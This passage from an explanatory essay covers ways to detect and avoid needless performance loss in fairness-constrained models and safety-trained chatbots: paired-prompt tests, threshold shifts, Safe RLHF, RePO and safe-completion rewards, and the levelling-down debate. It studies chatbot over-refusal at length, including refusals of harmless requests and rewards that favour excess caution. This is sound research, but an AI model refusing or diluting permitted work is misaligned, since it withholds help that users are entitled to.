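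3. Use the other half to check whether the candidate meets all three conditions by more than chance would explain. This gives a p-value, which is low when chance is a poor explanation.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value.
5. Conclude that the existing algorithm is improvable if the median is below half the usual cutoff, so 0.025 instead of 0.05.

Taking the median makes cheating harder. Someone who wanted to discredit an algorithm could keep splitting the data until one split gave a low p-value. If the splits were independent, 20 attempts at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

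Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large hospital used to enrol the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a care programme. They had records for 48,784 patients, 5,582 of them Black and the rest white. Because the programme was meant for the sickest people, they measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients in each group had the following year.

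Across seven splits, the enrolled Black patients averaged 6.5 illnesses and the enrolled white patients 5.1, so Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled. Under the candidate algorithms, the averages were 7.6 for Black patients and 7.4 for white patients. The median p-value was 0.0001. The observed gap shrank by about 82%, and the test supported a reduction of up to 64% without loss of accuracy for either group.

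The hospital's algorithm predicted how much patients' care would cost, while the candidates predicted how ill patients would be. When the researchers measured accuracy by expected cost instead, they could no longer establish an improvement. The hospital could therefore avoid the disparity if it aimed to reach the sickest patients, but the test did not show whether it could do so if it aimed to reach the patients whose care would cost the most.

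Their accuracy measure also covers only enrolled patients, so it has the same weakness as scoring helpfulness only over safe answers. An algorithm could raise the average for Black patients by enrolling only a few who were extremely ill. Such selective enrolment is unlikely to explain the result, because an earlier study of the same hospital algorithm found that predicting illness made enrolment more equal between the groups. A full report would still include the number of patients enrolled from each group.

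A negative result is harder to interpret, because failing to find a better model never proves that none exists. The data may be too limited to confirm an improvement, or the search method may be too weak to find one. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the test will eventually detect an improvement as the data grow, provided that the search method converges on one. They leave open how to tell whether a given method meets this condition.

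### Test pairs that differ in real danger

Finding that a model is dominated shows that something went wrong, but doesn't identify the cause. Pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, like many of those in XSTest, can show whether the model recognises the danger or only reacts to its surface features.

Averages can also hide whether a chatbot distinguishes harmless prompts from unsafe ones, so the developer should count results pair by pair. Suppose two chatbots are tested on pairs of one harmless and one unsafe prompt, and each answers half of the harmless prompts and refuses half of the unsafe ones. The first refuses both prompts in half of the pairs and answers both in the rest, so it never distinguishes harmless from unsafe. The second gets both prompts right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the rest.

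The same idea works for other constraints. To test hedging, a developer can pair a question about a real scientist with one about an invented scientist, which the model should decline to answer. To test robustness, the developer can alter one picture in two equally large ways, only one of which changes what people see in it. To test fairness, the developer can compare two patients' records that differ only in the symptom that matters.

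A person or model also has to judge the answers, and borderline ones, such as a partial answer with a warning, are the hardest. In the original XSTest evaluation, two people and GPT-4 labeled the responses. In the audit of 21 models, two automatic judges agreed closely on refusals but often disagreed about which answers were unsafe. A developer can use two judges, have people check the answers on which the judges disagree, and treat a model as dominated only if both judges produce the same ranking.

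### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index that tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. The index combines the company's versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with its own test of whether models keep refusing when users try to get around their refusals.

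The index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the first. Refusing a harmless request lowers a model's score, but by less than failing to refuse a harmful one. Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

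How much a weighted average of safety and helpfulness hides a loss of helpfulness depends on the weights. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. A model that refused every harmful request but answered only 70% of the harmless ones would score 90, the same as a model that got 90% of both right. Someone choosing a model for a school or a hospital would want to see both rates.

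The index also can't detect some kinds of over-refusal. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political opinions, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. A model that needlessly refuses to discuss someone's religion or disability could still score well.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block harmful requests or answers. This reflects how a determined user could reach each model, but a difference in scores between a proprietary and an open-weight model may come from a filter instead of from training.

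### Move the threshold

A model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones well but refuse at the wrong level of risk. Model X from the first section refused 300 of 900 harmless requests and answered 2 of 100 harmful ones. Suppose it gives every request a risk score between 0 and 1 and refuses those above 0.3. If raising the cutoff to 0.6 still stops 98 harmful requests but refuses only 20 harmless ones, the original cutoff was too low, and the developer can fix it without retraining.

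If the higher cutoff stops only 75 of the harmful requests, and every other cutoff involves a similar sacrifice, the model's scores don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones well enough. Moving the cutoff won't avoid the loss, but better training or more information may.

Chatbots usually have no visible risk score. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can instead use the refusal preference margin, which compares how likely the model is to refuse with how likely it is to help. For abstention, the developer can make the model answer every question, estimate the chance that each answer is right, and apply different thresholds outside the model, as Moon did.

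In fairness work, it's best to compare models at the same false alarm rate. In the invented hospital example, P and the baseline both flag 10% of healthy patients, but P finds far fewer ill ones, so its problem is not simply that it is too strict overall.

Developers should choose the threshold using one set of cases and measure the final results on another. Otherwise, a developer who tries enough thresholds will eventually find one that does well on the test by chance.

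### Try to restore the ability

A low score can mean that training destroyed an ability or that the model still has it but doesn't use it. Changing the prompt is the easiest way to find out which. One of Moon's models, for example, went from answering almost nothing to answering most questions when the prompt asked for a short reply.

Detecting an avoidable loss takes several new prompts, because the model may also react to the wording of any single one. The Decision Index v2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) uses ten wordings of the "I don't know" option. Another part changes 120 questions by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating a yes-or-no question, and measures whether the model's probabilities stay consistent. A model that abstains under one wording but answers correctly under the other nine still has the knowledge.

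When new prompts fail, the developer can retrain the model briefly on a few examples of the missing skill and test it on different ones. Because the retraining might teach the skill from scratch, the developer should also retrain a similar model that never had it, as a control. If 50 examples bring the constrained model back to its old score and leave the control far behind, the constrained model probably still had most of the skill. If both improve by the same amount, the developer can't tell whether the skill had survived.

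A model that withholds an ability may need only different instructions or a better threshold, but one that has lost the ability needs training that protects or rebuilds it.

After restoring the ability, the developer has to test the constraint again, because a prompt that makes a chatbot answer chemistry questions may also make it explain how to build a bomb. In that case, the prompt has only undone the safety training. If the restored model still meets the constraint and is no worse in any other way, it is a better model, which proves the loss was avoidable.

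## Training objectives that protect performance while meeting the constraint

Once a developer finds that a loss in performance was avoidable, the next step is to change the training objective to prevent it from recurring. In this invented example, five models diagnose an illness in two equally large groups of patients, and nobody can build any others.

| Model | Errors, group A | Errors, group B |
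|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 25% |
| J | 22% | 22% |
| K | 18% | 20% |
| L | 12% | 20% |
| M | 9% | 22% |

Only model J passes a strict test of equal error rates, although K, L and M all serve both groups at least as well. Four other objectives lead to different choices. In the table, r_a(h) is model h's error rate in group a, and domination refers only to error rates.

| Objective | Formula | Choice |
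|---|---|---|
| Minimum rate constraint | Lowest overall error with 1 − r_a(h) ≥ m for every group a | M if m = 78%, L if m = 80%, none if m = 85% |
| Minimax | Lowest value of max over a of r_a(h) | K or L |
| Undominated minimax | The same, but only among models that no other model dominates | L |
| No-harm condition | r_a(h) ≤ r_a(baseline) for every group a | M or the baseline |

None of them leads to J, but each has weaknesses of its own.

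### A floor for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity tests with minimum rate constraints. The developer sets a minimum for whichever rate matters most to the people affected, such as recall in cancer screening or the selection rate in hiring. Unlike a parity test, this constraint can't be met by lowering one group's rate.

An experiment on the Adult dataset compared enforcing demographic parity with setting a minimum selection rate for each group. It used separate decision thresholds for men and women, testing many combinations and discarding the dominated ones. As demographic parity was tightened, the selection rate of men, the advantaged group, kept falling. When the minimum selection rate was raised instead, women's rate rose until it reached men's, and then both rose together. A high enough minimum therefore produced parity without lowering either group's selection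 rate.

A selection-rate floor usually lowers overall accuracy more than ordinary parity with the same remaining gap, because the developer can no longer close part of the gap by rejecting borderline men. More than 75% of the people in the dataset have a negative label, so accuracy dropped a lot as the floor approached 100%. A lower floor reduces accuracy less. In one version, women's selection rate rose only as far as it would have under ordinary parity, and men's did not change. Of the versions compared, only ordinary parity lowered accuracy for men. All these results come from the training data, so they show how the objective behaves but not whether a floor would hold for new people.

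The fairness toolkit described in *OxonFair* (2024) lets developers set a minimum level of performance for every group. One example, on a set of skin images, requires recall of at least 70% in each group. Developers can also combine a parity requirement with a setting that forces levelling up.

A model can always meet a floor on recall alone by flagging everyone, but it may be unable to if the developer must also respect another limit. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and a hospital wants to find at least 90 of the ill patients in each. To do this, the model must flag 200 people in group A and 500 in group B, where its predictions are less accurate. If the hospital can scan only 500 people in total, no choice of thresholds meets both floors. The hospital needs a better model, more scanners or a lower floor. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes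 losses that scarce resources make necessary from levelling down that the fairness method causes.

A floor also doesn't protect performance above it. In the first example, a floor of 78% would allow accuracy in group A to fall from 90% to 78%. Only the instruction to minimise overall error prevents this, and it gives little protection to a small group. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't recommend a particular floor, because they think the acceptable level of harm should depend on the use.

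### Lowering the worst group's error

A developer who doesn't know where to set a floor can use minimax training, which makes the worst-served group's error as low as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, point out that this is at least as good for every group as equalising errors. Suppose some attainable model has the same error rate, g, in every group. No group's error under the minimax model can be above g, because the equal-error model would then have a lower maximum error.

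Their training method works in rounds:

1. Give each group a weight, starting with its share of the data.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted sum of the groups' error rates.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η · its error rate), where η is a small positive number, so that groups with more errors count for more in the next round.
4. After the last round, make each decision with a model drawn at random from all the rounds.

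The groups may overlap, and the finished model doesn't need a person's group membership as an input. That matters in lending, where the law may forbid using this information.

With K groups, the worst group's error is within ε of the best possible after ln K / (2ε²) rounds. For four groups, it takes about 280 rounds to get within 5 percentage points and about 6,900 to get within 1. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best model for the weights used in each round. No efficient method does this for classification errors in general, so developers use approximations. How well the result carries over to new people depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

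Plain minimax can still allow a model that is needlessly worse for one group. K and L both have a worst-group error of 20%, so they count as equally good, even though K makes 6 more errors per 100 patients in group A and no fewer in group B. The objective is also useless if it measures only false alarms, since a model that never flags anyone has none.

To break such ties, Diana and colleagues minimise overall error while keeping every group's error at or below a cap, γ. A cap of 20% gives L. The solution is never a dominated model, because the model that dominated it would also stay under the cap and have a lower overall error. Raising the cap slightly can also be worthwhile. A cap of 22% gives M, whose overall error is 15.5% instead of 16%. This version of minimax is the same as a minimum rate constraint on accuracy.

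Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, instead rule out dominated models first, then choose the remaining model with the lowest worst-group loss. They describe this as avoiding unnecessary harm.

Sometimes a law or policy requires equal error rates anyway. Martinez and colleagues prove that a developer can then deliberately worsen the undominated minimax model for the better-served groups until they match the worst-served one. No other equal-error model gives any group a lower error rate. Starting from L, this gives 20% errors in both groups, better than J's 22%. It also makes the harm of equalizing obvious, because group A gets 8 more errors per 100 patients and group B gains nothing. Martinez and colleagues leave policymakers to decide whether to equalize.

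Undominated minimax can still greatly increase one error rate to slightly reduce another. If one model has error rates of 20% and 5%, and another has 19.9% and 15%, neither dominates the other, and minimax selects the second.

With three or more groups, minimax can leave open how to treat everyone except the worst-off group. Suppose one undominated model has group error rates of 20%, 16% and 5%, and another has rates of 20%, 12% and 11%. They tie under minimax because both have a highest error rate of 20%. If the groups are the same size, the first model has the lower overall error. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) minimises the highest group error, then the second-highest, and so on, so it would select the second model.

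### Requiring that no group loses

A no-harm condition rules out such sacrifices directly. Tan and colleagues require that each group's average loss be no higher than under the baseline. This excludes L in the first example, because group A's error rate rises from 10% to 12%.

The baseline itself always meets the condition, so the developer still needs a reason to prefer another model. Tan and colleagues choose from each method's trained models in this order:

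1. If any model improves accuracy for both groups, choose the one with the smallest gap.
2. Otherwise, choose the smallest gap among models that help the worse-off group at the better-off group's expense.
3. If the remaining options harm both groups, choose the one closest to the baseline.

The last rule excludes the gap because, among models that harm both groups, the one with the smallest gap could be one that guesses at random.

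A badly tuned baseline makes the condition too easy to meet. Tan and colleagues therefore train many ordinary models and record the best accuracy any of them reached for each group. Their baseline is the model that comes closest to both figures. They find that the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and its learning rate clearly affected both accuracy and fairness, while network depth and batch size mattered less.

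The condition can also be incompatible with parity. If nobody can get group B's error rate below 20% and group A's starts at 10%, equalizing them requires harming group A. The developer can reduce the gap without harming anyone, but can't close it.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains several classifiers and a rule that assigns each person to one of them. No group should do worse than it would under a single shared classifier, and no group should do better with another group's classifier than with its own. Because these conditions use group averages, individuals may still do worse. The paper also reports how often both conditions hold for individual cases.

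### Separate scores for help and harm

A chatbot trained only to avoid harm can succeed by refusing, so its objective has to reward helpfulness as well. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, do this with two separate scoring models:

1. Crowdworkers check each response for 14 kinds of harm. They then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
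2. A *reward model*, R, learns to score helpfulness. A *cost model*, C, learns to score harm, with harmful responses above 0 and safe ones below.
3. The chatbot trains to make R − λC as high as possible on average. The penalty weight λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

The formal problem is

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's response, E is an average and d sets how strict the limit is.

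Ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately makes the crowdworkers' task clearer. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so a worker who can give only one ranking has to decide which matters more. Workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

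Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a chatbot that had learned only from example conversations. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model much more helpful. That improvement doesn't rule out the possibility that the safety limit reduced helpfulness, because Alpaca had never trained on human preferences, and any such training might have made it more helpful.

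In a more informative comparison, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. With weights of 5 or more, the chatbot became safer but less helpful, and with weights of 0.5 or less, the reverse happened. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the adjustable weight better than both. By the third round, the chatbot was already safe enough, so training mostly maintained its safety and improved its helpfulness.

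### Why a limit on the average can fail

Dai and colleagues started from a stricter rule, that every response must be safe, but it is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe a problem with the average that they call *safety compensation*. Suppose a chatbot responds to two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the chatbot meets a limit of 0 even though its second response is harmful.

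A limit on average cost can encourage a chatbot to refuse too many safe requests while still complying with some harmful ones. If a safe response has a cost of −4, making it more guarded might lower the cost to −10. The change doesn't make the response meaningfully safer, but it lowers the average, which leaves room for a harmful response elsewhere.

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, removes this incentive by counting a cost only when it is above zero:

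maximise E[R(x, y)] − λ · E[max(C(x, y), 0)]

In the example, the counted costs are 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the chatbot fails. Making the first response more guarded no longer helps. In practice, RePO sorts each batch of responses into safe and unsafe ones, then trains on the safe ones only for helpfulness and on the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost.

The table shows results for two small models. The change in helpfulness is in points on the reward model's scale, and the last two columns are percentages.

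| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 |
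| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 |

With Safe RLHF, Llama's average cost was well below the limit of 0, yet almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe. RePO made both models safer and slightly more helpful than they were at the start, so by these measures the helpfulness lost under Safe RLHF was avoidable.

However, these measures have weaknesses. The cost model that judged the responses was also used in training, and GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe, though it judged responses to mostly different prompts. RePO also had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF, so the results don't show that it reduced excess caution. Showing that would require counting refusals of harmless requests, which the main comparison doesn't do.

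Limits on individual responses also make errors in the cost model more serious. The combined cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation agreed with crowdworkers' safety labels only about 86% of the time. When a cost model misclassifies a harmless response as harmful, a per-response limit penalises it however safe the other responses are.

Another option is to compare the full range of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Their method, RAD, ranks each model's responses from least to most harmful and measures how much lower the new model's scores are at each point in the ranking. They report that models trained with RAD were safer than those trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful, including on a safety test unlike the training data.

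RAD's basic constraint averages the new model's improvements and counts any worsening as zero, so it too can let improvements on some responses make up for harm on others. Suppose the reference model's costs are −2 and 5 and the new model's are −12 and 7. The improvements are 10 and 0, which average 5, so the new model passes if the required improvement is 3, even though its worst response has become more harmful. Giving more weight to the costliest responses reduces this problem. With all the weight on the costlier of the two, the improvement is 0 and the model fails. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such weights for a medical chatbot and more even ones for a general assistant.

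### Rewarding the safest useful answer

Safe RLHF and RePO change how training balances helpfulness against harm. OpenAI also changed which responses count as good. Its earlier safety training taught models either to fully answer a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. This works badly for *dual-use requests*, whose answers could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

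Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one scoring model then rates how helpful each response is (h) and another rates how well it follows the safety policy (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

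r = h · s

A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. With invented scores for a dual-use request, the rewards might be:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Partial, safe answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Full, unsafe answer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The partial answer receives the most reward. A hard refusal is perfectly safe but receives almost none, so the model can no longer do well by refusing everything.

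The reward isn't a strict limit, though, and the result depends heavily on how severely the safety model scores violations. If it scored the full answer at 0.7 instead of 0.2, that answer would earn 0.7 and beat the partial one. The unsafe answer in the table also earns more than the hard refusal, so a model that can't write a good partial answer might learn to give the unsafe one. A refusal with useful alternatives would prevent this if its helpfulness score were above 0.2.

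In one of two tests of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and compared them on roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, it scored slightly higher on harmless and dual-use prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones.

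GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful on all three kinds of prompt. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

On malicious prompts, a hard refusal scores 1, a response that teaches the user about safety scores 2, and one with suitable alternatives can score 3. A model can therefore gain a point or more just by refusing more usefully, which makes the large gain on these prompts less impressive than it looks. The small gain on harmless prompts is better evidence about over-refusal.

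The helpfulness scores also cover only safe answers, so they don't show how much help users got overall. A human evaluation avoids this problem, because reviewers compared both models' answers to each prompt, safe or not. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. This is the strongest evidence that the refusal-trained model's loss of helpfulness was avoidable.

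GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### A user who gets less than before

Safe-completion training can also make a model less useful to a legitimate user, as the main example in the paper by Yuan and colleagues shows. In that example, a user asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out that the user could be preparing a 4th of July display or building explosives.

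The older model, o3, answered fully with specific figures. GPT-5 declined to give the figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. A professional preparing a legal display therefore gets less help from GPT-5 than from o3.

The published helpfulness scores may not reflect this loss because they cover only safe answers. If the safety grader marks o3's full answer as unsafe, that answer doesn't count towards o3's average, however useful it was to the professional.

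However, o3 was not reliably useful to this person either. When the researchers asked for the same information in more threatening language, o3 refused completely. Because its behaviour depended on wording, o3 could refuse a professional who phrased the question carelessly and still answer an attacker who sounded professional. GPT-5's response gives both of them less detail.

Whether the professional's loss is avoidable depends on whether the model can distinguish the professional from an attacker. If it sees only the text, and an attacker can send exactly the same text, the developer has to choose between giving the figures to both and refusing them to both. Safe-completion training doesn't remove this trade-off, but it reduces the professional's loss because the model still offers general help.

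### Training data that separates similar requests

For many other requests, the text contains enough information to determine the right response, and the model only has to learn to use it. Suppose every training prompt that contains the word "kill" is paired with a refusal. A model can then achieve a low loss on those prompts by reacting only to that word. If the data also include a question about how to kill a Python process, paired with a helpful answer, the model has to use the rest of the prompt to respond correctly in both cases.

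Training on correctly labelled borderline prompts greatly reduced Llama-2-7B's refusals, as described earlier, but the content of the training responses also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split ordinary safety responses into a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons for it.

They trained four models, each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. The responses to the harmful requests contained a refusal, the reasons for it, or both, depending on the version of the data. In another version, the reasons also named the requested act. For a request about counterfeit money, the response included "counterfeiting is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal".

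The harmless requests that resemble harmful ones appeared only in the tests. When its training responses included stock refusals, one model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When they contained reasons but no stock refusals, it explained how to inflate the balloon and still declined to help blow up a house.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that two of the models answered, using two tests of harmless prompts and two of harmful ones.

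| Model | Training responses | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal and reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasons only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasons naming the act | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal and reasons | 49 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | Reasons only | 75 | 77 | 4 | 6 |
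| Mistral-7B | Reasons naming the act | 83 | 85 | 6 | 8 |

Removing the stock refusal made both models answer many more harmless prompts. It also slightly increased the number of harmful prompts they answered, especially for Mistral. On four tests of jailbreaks and other harmful requests, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained on refusals and reasons, and their general ability was similar.

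The stock phrase seems to do harm mainly because it never varies. When Kim and Kim began every list of reasons with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, Llama still answered only 44% and 46% of the prompts in the two tests of harmless requests. Using 15 different styles of refusal raised both figures to 55%. A model can easily learn to produce a fixed opening whenever it sees a few alarming words, but to explain itself it has to respond to the particular request.

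In another experiment, Kim and Kim tested the link to single words by adding the stock refusal only to training responses whose prompts contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88% with reasons alone, and its answers to questions about drugs and stealing didn't change. The pattern was less clear for "money". Attaching refusals to that word lowered the share of harmless "money" questions Llama answered from 60% to 36%, but attaching them to any of the other four words also lowered it to 42%. Each percentage is based on only 50 questions.

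### Counting losses and telling cases apart

The objectives that work all account for the performance a model could lose. A no-harm condition counts each group's losses, safe-completion training multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, and TRADES, a robustness method, includes a term for performance on ordinary images. Scoring rules for confidence must reward right answers for the same reason, and reward-based safety training can add rewards for maths and code answers that can be checked.

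Counting a loss doesn't always make it avoidable, because the model also has to be able to tell the cases apart. Martinez and colleagues give a formula that shows why. For a person with features x, the best prediction under group weights μ_a is

h(x) = Σ μ_a · p(x | a) · p(y | x, a) / Σ μ_a · p(x | a)

Here p(x | a) is how common the features are in group a, and p(y | x, a) is the chance of the outcome for people in that group with those features. Suppose loan applicants with the same features are equally common in two groups, but 80% of them would repay in group A and 40% in group B. With equal weights, the model predicts 60% for all of them. That adds 0.04 to the average squared error in each group, compared with the best prediction for that group. If group B gets three times group A's weight, the prediction becomes 50%. The added error falls to 0.01 in group B but rises to 0.09 in group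 A.

Changing the weights only moves the loss from one group to the other. If the lender had other information that revealed each applicant's group and could lawfully use it, the model could predict 80% for one group and 40% for the other, and neither would lose anything. Martinez and colleagues prove that the conflict also disappears if the features explain the outcome so well that group membership adds nothing. In lending, a record of past repayments might do this. Removing the conflict in the fireworks question would take reliable evidence of who is asking.

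## When a loss for everyone is a fair price

When a model cannot tell a professional from an attacker, some loss is necessary, and the developer has to decide whether the constraint is worth that loss. For limits on the gap between groups, the decision depends partly on whether equality has any value when it helps nobody. For limits on harmful answers, it depends mostly on how much damage a harmful answer could do.

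### The levelling-down objection

FairMixup, one of the fairness methods tested on celebrity photographs, narrowed the gap between groups by making the model perform worse for both. Almost everyone would prefer the original model, but whether the smaller gap was good in any way is less obvious.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, discusses a general version of this problem. Some people believe that inequality is bad in itself, and not only because of its effects. The levelling-down objection to this belief runs as follows:

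1. Suppose it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others.
2. If something is bad in itself, removing it is an improvement in one respect, however that happens.
3. A disaster could remove an inequality by making the better-off people as badly off as everyone else, without helping anyone.
4. The disaster would therefore be an improvement in one respect.
5. But a change that is worse for some people and better for nobody is not an improvement in any respect.
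6. The belief in step 1 must therefore be false.

In the starkest example, half of all people are blind, and someone blinds the other half. Nobody gains, yet anyone who accepts step 1 has to say that this is better in one way. The objection is that there is nothing good about it. Replying only that blinding people would be wrong isn't enough, because most people who value equality also value welfare and can agree that the result is far worse overall.

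Parfit describes an alternative, the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. People high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. Similarly, on this view, a badly off person's claim to help doesn't depend on anyone else being better off. Raising recall from 70% to 75% in the worse-served group can then matter more than raising it from 90% to 95% in the other, but lowering the better-served group's recall to 70% has no value.

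A person can also value equality for itself and still never prefer levelling down on balance. Parfit calls people with this view moderates. If everyone starts at a welfare level of 100, moderates welcome a change that leaves half at 100 and raises half to 200, because nobody loses. But they may reject a change that lowers half to 70 and raises half to 200, even though total welfare rises. A moderate developer would reject FairMixup's result but might accept a large loss for one group in return for a smaller gain for a worse-off group.

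### Two replies

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, rejects step 5, the claim that nothing can be better or worse unless it is better or worse for someone. His counterexample compares two afterlives. In the first, saints fare well and murderers fare badly. In the second, the saints fare just as well, but the murderers fare even better than the saints. The second is worse for nobody, yet many people think there is something bad about it.

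In another of Temkin's examples, a generation can either use up natural resources and have children now, or save resources and have children a few years later. The children would be different people in each case. If the parents use up the resources, their children have poorer lives than the later children would have had, but these children would not otherwise have existed. Using up the resources is therefore worse for nobody, though most people think it is the worse choice.

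If these examples succeed, step 5 is false and the objection fails. But they don't show that equality itself can be good without being good for anyone. In the afterlife example, the outcome seems bad because people don't get what they deserve, and patients whose cancers a model detects have done nothing to deserve a worse model. Temkin does think equality has this kind of value but would not blind anyone to achieve it: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

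*What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (O'Neill, 2008) defends equality without claiming that inequality is bad in itself. It objects to large inequalities because they can mark some people as inferior, give others power over them and weaken their self-respect. O'Neill compares a society in which half the people are at 100 and half at 150 with one in which everyone is at 99. If the richer society is full of servility and domination, the poorer one is better in one respect. O'Neill thinks it could also be better overall, because living as equals has a value beyond its effect on each person's welfare.

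This reply supports a worse model only if the gap between groups affects how people stand toward one another. Suppose a police face-recognition system wrongly matches members of one group to wanted suspects far more often than others. People in that group might reasonably feel that the police treat them as suspects. Making the system equally unreliable for everyone could remove that insult, but it would also lead to more wrongful arrests. It is harder to see how missing more cancers in one group would improve anyone's standing.

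Levelling down can also be an insult in itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed all its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access to public pools, but white officials had shown that they would rather have no pools than share them.

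### When levelling down could be justified in machine learning

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down follows directly if a law or policy requires strict equality, or if the developer values equality above everything else. They also describe two situations where it could serve a further purpose.

One justification for levelling down is that it removes an unfair advantage. Many US colleges have spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's, and most could not afford to give every team that much, so equalising the budgets means cutting some men's teams. But this argument applies to scarce resources, and detecting fewer cancers in men doesn't make a model any better at detecting them in women. If scanners are scarce, scanning fewer men could free places for women, but that would move a benefit from one group to the other, whereas levelling down takes the benefit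 away without giving it to anyone.

A loss for everyone can also be justified as a protest. In Benton County, Oregon, officials faced a lawsuit over their plan to let same-sex couples marry. They stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether the state's marriage law was valid. The measure was temporary and supported the people the law excluded. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly lower a model's performance for the advantaged group, so that nobody could profit from selling it until it worked well for everyone.

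They conclude that these justifications rarely fit current practice, because developers who apply fairness methods seldom state such a purpose or even notice the levelling down. Levelling down can't put pressure on anyone as a protest if nobody notices it. A developer who wants to protest can instead withhold the model, which makes the same point without giving patients worse diagnoses.

How much harm an error would do also matters. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of rabies, which doctors should treat even after a negative test because a missed case is so dangerous. Many patients then receive treatment they don't need. This reasoning has nothing to do with equality, and a developer might use it to justify making a chatbot refuse many harmless requests.

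### The argument from stakes

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Answering it does good worth B if it is harmless and harm worth H if it is not, while refusing counts as zero. On average, answering is worth

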